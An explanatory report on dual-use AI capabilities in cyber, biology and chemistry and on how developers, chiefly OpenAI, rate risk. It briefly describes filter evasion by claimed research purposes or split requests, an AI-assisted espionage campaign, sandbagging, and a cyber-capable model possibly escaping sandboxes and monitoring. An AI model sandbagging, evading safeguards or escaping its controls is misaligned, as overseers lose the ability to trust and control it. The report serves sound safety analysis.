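# Dual-Use AI Capabilities in Cybersecurity, Biology and Chemistry, and How Developers Rate Their Risk

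## What dual-use means and how developers report risk

An AI capability is dual-use when people can use it for good or harm with much the same knowledge and steps. A model that finds software flaws helps companies fix them and criminals exploit them. A model that explains why a virus culture failed helps a vaccine researcher, and could help someone trying to grow a virus as a weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models test for such abilities before release, rate the results against thresholds they set themselves, and publish a summary. They use the ratings to help decide what protections a model needs and, for some models, who may use it.

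### From export control to AI models

"Dual-use" is an older term in trade law. The European Union has controlled exports of dual-use goods since 1994 (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2021) and replaced the rules in 2009 and 2021. The current regulation covers items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses, according to EUR-Lex's summary of the law, *Dual use export controls*. The European Parliament's *List of dual-use items* (2021) adds items that may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Customs officers can apply this definition because the items are listed and have to cross a border.

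In the life sciences, "dual-use" also applies to knowledge, which customs checks cannot intercept. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. It recommends controls including project review by researchers' own institutions, screening by companies that synthesise biological material, and limits on publishing exceptionally dangerous procedures.

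*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a more direct example from chemistry. Researchers took a generative drug-discovery model designed to minimise toxicity and reversed that objective. Within hours, the model had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new. A list of candidates is still a long way from a weapon. Similarly, in biology, a novel genetic sequence is not enough to make a dangerous pathogen, because the organism would also need traits such as efficient replication in a host, transmissibility and the ability to evade immunity.

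OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the term "dual-use" to the three areas the company tracks most closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each area, developers have to control an ability within a general-purpose product that people also use for ordinary tasks such as drafting emails.

### Terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it to break in. A proof of concept falls between the two. It is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, such as an input that crashes a program. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

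A hardened target is a system built to resist attack, with modern protections switched on. The distinction matters a lot in the ratings because test environments tend to be less well defended than the systems attackers face. OpenAI acknowledged this about its simulated networks in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). They do not yet reproduce the defences and monitoring that could disrupt an intruder, and they contain less clutter than a network people have worked in for years, which makes the right path easier to find.

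Much of the recent concern is about agents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out a multi-step task, using tools and needing relatively little human help. A long-horizon task is one with many dependent steps that would take a skilled person hours or days. A model can be good at the separate steps and still fail at the whole task. When the security lab Irregular tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for OpenAI, the model succeeded on average in 88% of attempts at isolated network-attack challenges and 73% of attempts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On long scenarios, which also require planning and recovery from mistakes, the average was 11%. Even so, the model solved five of the eleven scenarios, while GPT-5.2, released months earlier, had solved one.

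### Terms from the laboratory

A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells and chemicals. Experiments there often fail for reasons that are not in any manual. Avoiding these failures takes tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people learn by doing and rarely write down. To test for it, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out 52 procedures they had used, plant realistic errors in them, and describe the failed results. The model has to find and correct the errors.

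Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the direct way to measure it, in which some people attempt a task with the model, others attempt it with, say, only the internet, and researchers compare the results. For weapons, conducting or publishing such a study could breach national security rules or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. It is uncertain how well the results carry over to a real weapon.

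Any statement about uplift depends on who gets the help and what they had before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes company documents that differ on both. OpenAI's biology threshold measures help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. A novice in these documents has some technical training. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's 2025 policy gave an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example of basic training. Microsoft defines an expert as someone with a doctorate-level education in a related field.

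*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes many thresholds for not making clear whether a novice or an expert is operating the model, which can change the outcome entirely in cybersecurity. It also criticizes many frameworks for comparing a new model with earlier AI systems, which makes each generation look like a small step even if the difference from a world without AI keeps growing.

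Refusals also complicate testing. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may refuse questions it could answer, so developers often test a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. Calculating a refusal-adjusted score takes less work. On one multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat the expert baseline of 80% when OpenAI made this adjustment by counting every refusal or partial answer as correct, but fell below it otherwise. Readers therefore need to know whether a quoted score was adjusted.

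### From threat model to release decision

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer makes its decisions under a standing policy, usually called a frontier safety framework. Most of these frameworks share a sequence of steps, and OpenAI's cybersecurity rating of GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 illustrates all of them.

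Developers start with a threat model, a plausible account of how someone could cause severe harm with a model's help. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had done severe harm and concluded that each had required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or stay unnoticed. A developer then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a written description of an ability that obliges the company to act once a model has it. OpenAI's lower threshold for cybersecurity, High, covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks.

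OpenAI then matched a test to each skill: professional-level hacking puzzles, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, and fifteen scenarios on simulated networks. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed eleven of the fifteen scenarios, where a pass meant at least one success in sixteen tries. Developers often also set an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance that suggests, but does not prove, that a model has reached the capability threshold. For the laboratory test with planted errors, OpenAI set it at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, so most experts scored no higher than that.

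Developers then have to interpret the scores, which can mislead in both directions. Better prompting or longer runs might bring out more ability than the testers saw, which is why OpenAI calls its results a lower bound. But the scores can also overstate ability, because the simulated networks are easier than real ones. OpenAI says strong results on all three cyber tests are "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. It treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High as a precaution, because the model had met every preset warning score and OpenAI could not rule out that it had the ability. The rating therefore does not mean that OpenAI had confirmed the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 for the same reason, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons.

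The rating triggers safeguards, which are measures against misuse or unauthorised action. They include refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, checks on accounts, and protection of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. OpenAI produces one report on the model's capabilities and another on the design and testing of the safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides whether to release the model.

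Everyone in that last step works for the company that wants to release the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers, and its first recommendation on OpenAI's framework is to remove the leadership's power to override the advisory group. The institute also found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Some frameworks omit parts of the chain. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, all had measures to protect a deployed model, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

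### Who publishes a framework

As of December 2026, the developers with published frameworks include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which the Future of Life Institute credits with new or updated versions. They also include Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver, which were on METR's list a year earlier. The institute found no frameworks at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Publication began as a voluntary practice in 2023, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires it of large developers, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes similar schemes in New York and Illinois. The law firm ZwillGen reads the Californian law as allowing a system card to double as the required transparency report. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for that law, and OpenAI (2026) has written one for both California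 and the European Union, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The frameworks differ in their names and risk scales. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and has used numbered AI Safety Levels, OpenAI rates models High or Critical, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and Microsoft grades from low to critical. Some frameworks also include risk categories that others lack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) points out that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold for cybersecurity.

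### Capability, likelihood and remaining risk

A rating is usually a statement about capability, meaning what the model can do under test. Readers easily take it for a statement about how likely harm is, or about how much risk remains once the safeguards are on. Anterola and colleagues offer a simple formula that keeps these apart. For any one route to harm, the expected harm in a year is

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

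where $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm done by a success. The model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. They then multiply by a factor for the manner of release. Open access through a public interface counts as 1 and access for vetted users as less. Weights that anyone can download can count as more than 1, because people can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its protections.

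Suppose, hypothetically, that criminals make a thousand attempts a year, one in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs a million dollars. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate adds another $10 million if everyone can use it. A model with the same capability adds $2 million if only vetted users can use it and that restriction multiplies the added harm by a factor of 0.2.

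An attacker's chance of success also depends on getting through every stage of the attack. If there are four stages and each has a 50% chance, the overall chance is one in sixteen. A model that makes one stage certain doubles that to one in eight, but if another stage is nearly impossible, the overall chance stays close to zero.

The main sceptical argument about biological weapons is that even with a capable AI model, novices would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts hold this view. They also cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The view and the test result can both be true, but there is no good evidence on how AI changes the odds at each stage, so the test score cannot be converted into a probability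 of attack. Anterola and colleagues ran into this problem. They could calculate illustrative figures for cyberattacks, resting partly on their own assumptions, but they judged the evidence on biology too thin to support any number.

Developers' thresholds differ in what they measure. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm at severe scale. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold and fall short of Google DeepMind's without either company having made a mistake.

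Safeguards lower a model's remaining risk without reducing its capability. OpenAI's advisory group found that the protections on GPT-5.4 Thinking sufficiently minimised the cyber risk, but the model kept its High rating. How much risk remains depends on whether users can get past the protections. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have bypassed filters by claiming a legitimate research purpose or using alternative terms. A less capable model with downloadable weights can leave more risk than a stronger one behind a well-guarded interface, because users can remove the downloadable model's safeguards.

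## Why skills that help defenders also help attackers

Safeguards are hard to build in much of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry because harmful work looks like useful work. A developer that blocks the harmful use usually blocks some of the useful one too. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on things outside the model, such as how quickly software maintainers fix their products. People often conclude that attackers must gain more, but this does not follow from both sides needing the same skills.

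### Software, biology and chemistry

Someone who maintains a widely used program might read the code, find a place where it handles input incorrectly, and confirm the flaw with a proof of concept. They would then judge how severe the flaw is, based on whether an outsider could reach that code and what reaching it would let the outsider do. Finally, they would write a patch.

An attacker reads the same code as a maintainer, looks for the same flaw, confirms it to avoid wasting time on a false alarm, and judges whether it is worth using. Their work differs only after that, when the attacker builds an exploit and the maintainer writes a patch. Penetration testing removes even that difference, because companies pay testers to break into their systems, and the testers write exploits and move through the network much as a criminal would. They differ from the criminal only in their target and the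 owner's permission, and a model cannot infer either from the code.

Anthropic (2026) uses Claude models defensively to search open-source software for flaws, and publishes a running count of the results. In the year to 2 November 2026, the models reported 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms checked 6,376 by hand and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The firms also assess severity and write a report for the software's maintainer. Each confirmed flaw would be just as useful to an attacker who learned of it first. Until a finding's disclosure window closes, Anthropic withholds the project's name and publishes little more than severity ratings, dates and a cryptographic fingerprint that lets outsiders check the details later.

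In biology, the overlap is clearest in troubleshooting. A vaccine researcher often has to grow a virus in order to study it, and sometimes it does not grow. The researcher describes what they did and saw, the model suggests likely causes and a comparison that would distinguish them, and the researcher runs it and reports back. Someone who wanted the virus as a weapon would run into many of the same failures and benefit from the same diagnosis. A safeguard can take the virus's name into account, but scientists also develop vaccines against dangerous viruses.

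Specialised biology models, which developers train on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, also help both defenders and attackers. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper from June 2026, gives the example of a model that designs therapeutic antibodies against influenza. Someone could misuse the same model to help a virus attach to the cells it infects. According to the paper, such models also replace some laboratory trial and error with computer predictions, which saves time for anyone who uses them.

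The chemistry example is the reversed drug-discovery model that Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022. It reportedly generated 40,000 candidates in six hours (Suuberg, 2022, *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*). According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, the output included known chemical weapons and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make or test any of them.

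The experiment was close to the company's ordinary work. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team had already used the software to look for drugs with the same target in the body as one chemical weapon, because such drugs can help treat Alzheimer's disease. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from a co-author's university, called the result a wake-up call for the industry. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied that the world already has more than enough chemical warfare agents. That limits the list's value to an attacker, but the overlap remains, because the team showed that they had to change little to turn a drug-discovery tool towards harm.

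### Why the overlap grows with capability

A weak tool helps mostly people who are already skilled. A search engine can find a manual, but the user has to know what to look for and be able to tell when the manual is wrong. Developing that judgement takes years, usually in a university or a company, and this has kept many people with bad intentions from doing much harm. A capable model supplies some of the judgement along with the facts. According to the technology news site DIGIT's summary of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models now help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was once beyond them. In cybersecurity, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025.

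Better models can also carry out more of an attack. A model that can find a flaw but not exploit it favours defence, because the attacker still has to do the hardest part, while the maintainer may already have enough to write a patch. This advantage shrinks when the model can also write the exploit. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while its successor in the test, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 181 times.

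A user can also split a harmful project into requests that each look like ordinary work, and a classifier that checks one request at a time may not block any of them. Splitting used to require some expertise, because somebody had to know how to divide the job and reassemble the results. But *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, in which the attackers used Claude to help break complex attacks into parts and to automate 80–90% of the operation.

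Cost also matters. For the simulated network attacks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and judged that more would probably have improved the results further. If spending more on tokens improves results, each fall in price puts the same results within reach of attackers with less money, and of the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software.

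### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small gains in reliability can make a large difference to long tasks. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model has the same chance $p$ of getting each one right, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the whole task. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
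| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Raising a model's reliability from 90% to 99% per step means it usually completes a twenty-step task instead of usually failing, even though the gain looks modest on a test of single steps. A model has about an even chance of completing a seven-step task at 90% reliability, and a 69-step task at 99%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task about ten times as long, whether the task is securing a network or breaking into one.

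Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to minutes instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord found that this simple curve fitted data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, about as well as METR's own more complex one.

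The independence assumption leaves out several factors, some of which would raise the estimated chance of success and others lower it. One is the ability to recover from mistakes, as when a programmer notices a failed test and goes back. If a model with 90% reliability on each step caught and repaired half its errors, its chance of completing twenty steps would rise from 12% to 36%. Ord noticed that human success fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. A mix of people with different abilities could produce the same pattern.

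Tasks also differ in difficulty, so errors cluster in the harder ones. If a model makes no errors on half of all tasks and gets each step right 80% of the time on the other half, its average reliability is still 90%, but it completes about 51% of twenty-step tasks. This makes the data hard to interpret. By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

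Zhao also found that long tasks are harder than the formula implies. In four experiments, two open-weight models worked through tasks whose steps a computer could check. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect on real work is unknown, but a model that performs a step reliably in a short test may be less reliable at the same step in a longer job.

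Finally, an attacker may be able to retry a failed attack. A model that completes an attack one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Retrying works best where software can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded and nobody is watching, but real networks are often monitored. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said the main driver of the risk is the models' ability to work for extended periods, but that defenders would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

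### How long a task models can complete

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human in the comparison is also closer to a new hire than to someone who already knows the project.

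METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, estimated that the best public models could complete tasks about 12 hours long with 50% reliability, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours. At 80% reliability, the estimate was about an hour and a half. METR thought the companies' unreleased models could probably complete tasks of 16 hours or more at 50% reliability, and of 3 to 4 hours at 80%. Its test suite cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes.

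With a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues at METR found a factor of four to six in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the 2026 figures imply about eight. Large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length would explain the larger gaps. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would have helped only with the last group.

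AISI measures cybersecurity tasks separately and uses 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Its November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months, or slightly under threefold growth a year. For software tasks in general, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 197 days (6.5 months) over the whole period it covers, but AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time since late 2024 has been about 4.2 months.

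By May 2026 AISI's test was nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable, so these results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. However, the tasks were self-contained and AISI's simulated networks were undefended, so a long horizon does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company's network. Both institutes' figures also predate OpenAI's Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that OpenAI could not rule out its Critical rating for that model.

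### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

The strongest evidence that attackers gain more than defenders is how slowly people fix the flaws that models find. According to a mailing-list message at Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May 2026, and the maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and they had patched 629. The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws roughly tripled. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, more than half of those flaws would still have been open on 2 November. Users also remain exposed until they install a patch.

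These figures need some care. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, and many of the rest are recent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company has also removed duplicates from its totals, so the two dates are not perfectly comparable. Other projects have done better. The security firm Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases by August, and maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, about 23%, with another 213 fixes waiting. Its project supplies patches as well as reports, which may help, but finding flaws has still become much faster than fixing them.

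Slow patching helps attackers only if they can find the same flaws. To do that they need a comparable model, and vetted defenders tend to get the most capable ones first. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts one rival model 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. If that gap is typical, defenders have about half a year's head start, and at the patching pace in Anthropic's reports, most flaws would still be unpatched when it ended.

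Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can read the source code of their own products, while an outsider attacking commercial software often has only the finished program. They can also test their products for weeks without hiding, and can start before release. But attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone. AISI's tests also include reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates without its source code. As models improve at this, keeping source code secret protects commercial software less.

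Earlier automation of bug-finding gives some reason for calm. In a forum discussion of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the creator of afl-fuzz, a tool that bombards a program with malformed input to make it crash, estimated that such tools had already automated at least 80% of vulnerability research. They found tens of thousands of bugs in critical software, and the world coped. The comparison with AI is stronger for finding flaws than for using them, because an attacker who found a crash still needed skill to build an exploit. Finding old flaws can also help defenders. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that some of the flaws the security company AISLE found in the encryption library OpenSSL dated from 1998. Attackers could have found them at any point since, but can't use them once people install the patches. If old flaws are fixed faster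 than programmers write new ones, defenders will gain the advantage in the long run, possibly after some bad years.

### Proofs instead of patches

Formal verification could change the balance more than faster patching. It means proving mathematically that a program has some property, with another program checking the proof line by line. A proof can cover every input of a given kind, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The obstacle has been the labour involved. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), proving the core of one operating system, seL4, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

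In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method. The libraries already had tests that fed random input to particular entry points and checked for crashes. The team restated what each test checked for as a mathematical property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The proofs show that, for 239 entry points, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. During the work, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

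Formal verification helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker gains little from a proof that a program is safe, and a stronger model cannot find an exception to a correct proof. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security may therefore stop depending on a race to patch. Galois works in formal verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Attackers can still benefit from attempting a proof, because a failed attempt can lead straight to a flaw.

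The guarantees are also narrow. They apply only to single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and only to the chosen entry points. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described a proof covering the full run of a program on the much more common x86 processors. A program can also be insecure without crashing. Anthropic's list of disclosed flaws includes one in the chat software Rocket.Chat that let an outsider skip the login and become an administrator. A no-crash proof would not have ruled out this flaw, because someone has to specify the right property first. That is part of why Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, does not take "formally verified" to mean free of bugs, despite being optimistic about the technique.

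The general claim that attackers gain more from AI than defenders is unproven. The patching figures support it for old software with few maintainers, at least until the backlog shrinks, but it may already be false for small, critical components that have been verified.

### Why biology is different

A software attack can happen entirely on computers, so a model with the right access can write an exploit, run it and revise it within minutes if it fails. A biological attack requires physical steps, which can take days and which a model cannot retry on its own. Defenders can also intervene at these steps, for example through the companies that synthesise genetic material. Chemistry has similar barriers. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a paper from July 2026, observes that anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge can now use machine learning in chemistry, but long-standing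 laws restrict who may make or hold certain compounds and their ingredients.

If an attack gets through, however, defenders are much worse off in biology than in software. A maintainer can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. For a new disease, scientists have to design and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed at record speed and still took most of 2020. There is also no equivalent of a machine-checked proof to show that a human body will resist every virus of a certain kind.

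In the formula of Anterola and colleagues, each attempt at a biological attack therefore has a lower chance of success than a cyberattack but would do much more harm if it succeeded. AI that is better at troubleshooting could raise that chance. The potential harm is large enough that a developer may reasonably restrict a biology capability on weaker evidence than it would demand for a cyber one.

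## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: what High and Critical mean

OpenAI bases its risk ratings on a single policy document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose current, second version is dated 15 April 2025. The 21-page framework defines two ratings, High and Critical, and commits OpenAI to certain steps when a model reaches either. Much of this depends on a few phrases, some of them vaguer than the ratings suggest.

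### Which risks OpenAI tracks

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2017 NotPetya attack, often described as the costliest cyberattack so far, caused around $10 billion in damage, far below that economic threshold. OpenAI has other safety measures for lesser harms.

Some capabilities are "tracked categories", which OpenAI measures at each release the framework covers. The risk a capability creates must meet five criteria:

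1. Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would be on the scale defined above.
4. Net new: people could not cause this harm with the tools of about 2021, at least not at that scale, at that cost or with those skills.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once it has begun.

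Three categories qualify for tracking: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Nuclear weapons do not, because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. OpenAI also dropped persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023, arguing that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. That argument is fair for slanted articles and election spam, but less convincing for the top persuasion level of 2023, which described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

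Under the second criterion, a danger can stay out of the ratings because it is hard to test for. OpenAI puts several such dangers in a second list, the "research categories". One is sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. Sandbagging could make every other rating too low, so OpenAI plans either to find test methods that overcome it or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

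### The two thresholds

Under OpenAI's general definitions, a High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI then defines both levels more specifically for each category.

| Category and rating | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Security controls at the High standard; safeguards against misuse at the High standard before external release |
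| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or, connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard; work on public policy and pandemic preparedness |
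| Cybersecurity, High | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws | Security controls and misuse safeguards as for biology; safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use; work on better cyberdefence |
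| Cybersecurity, Critical | With tools, finds zero-days and builds working exploits for them, at every severity level, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and without human help; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified standards for Critical safeguards and security controls |

"Counterfactual" assistance is help the person could not have got otherwise, so the High biology threshold is about uplift. It also applies only to novices and known threats. On this wording, a model that helped a trained virologist grow a known pathogen twice as fast would not be High. A model that helped an expert develop a new but fairly weak agent would not be High either, and it would not be Critical, because only highly dangerous agents count towards that threshold. OpenAI's benchmark for "highly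 dangerous" is an agent comparable to those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which it describes as deadly and easily transmitted.

The cyber thresholds leave more to judgement. OpenAI does not define "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant", so a company's main server and a neglected test machine might both count as reasonably hardened. The Critical threshold is clearer in one respect, because meeting either of its two conditions is enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* repeated this rule in September 2026, when the company gave its first Critical rating.

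Cybersecurity is also the only category in which a High rating triggers safeguards against the model itself. OpenAI reasons that a model able to attack other people's computers could also attack OpenAI's. If it could also work for long periods without direction, it might get past the sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running a model) and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control every other risk. A model that is good only at biology poses no comparable threat to these controls.

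OpenAI's evidence on chemistry is indirect. The company builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but prioritises biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole category, because a biological attack could do more harm. This is a reasonable use of limited testing time but a weaker measure of chemical capability, because diagnosing a failed virus culture and planning a chemical synthesis are different skills. If a model were much better at chemistry than at biology, the biological scores would not show it, and the model's rating could be too low.

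### Two ratings instead of four

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has only two levels, High and Critical. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also had low and medium, and people still sometimes describe the scale as running from low to critical. OpenAI removed the lower two levels because they played no part in how it ran the process, so a model below High in a given category now has no rating there.

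The older system also rated each model twice, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore release a model that scored high before safeguards and medium after them. In version 2 the rating describes capability alone, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately, so it can now release a model rated High, or even Critical, without breaking its rules.

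The thresholds also changed. In 2023 the Critical cyber threshold required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could ever achieve. Version 2 requires them only for many hardened critical systems, which is much easier. The biology thresholds mostly became harder to meet. A model that enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known threat would have been Critical in 2023, but would now be High on that ground alone. The High threshold also no longer covers helping experts develop weaker novel threats, although in 2023 OpenAI had called such threats a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. A Critical rating from 2026 therefore can't be interpreted using the 2023 definitions.

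### How a model gets its rating

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as agents for internal use if they are a substantial step up in capability. Changes to an existing model can also require testing, for example if OpenAI lets customers retrain it or publishes its weights.

Automated tests come first, each with an indicative threshold. In biology they cover five stages: developing the initial idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent, formulating it and releasing it. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could. They use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and keep working on a task) and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testers should also try retraining the model, since attackers could do the same.

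OpenAI can follow these tests with what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, or assessments by outside organisations. These take more resources and are not automatic. Staff compile the automated results, and anything that affects their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether a deep dive is needed to find out.

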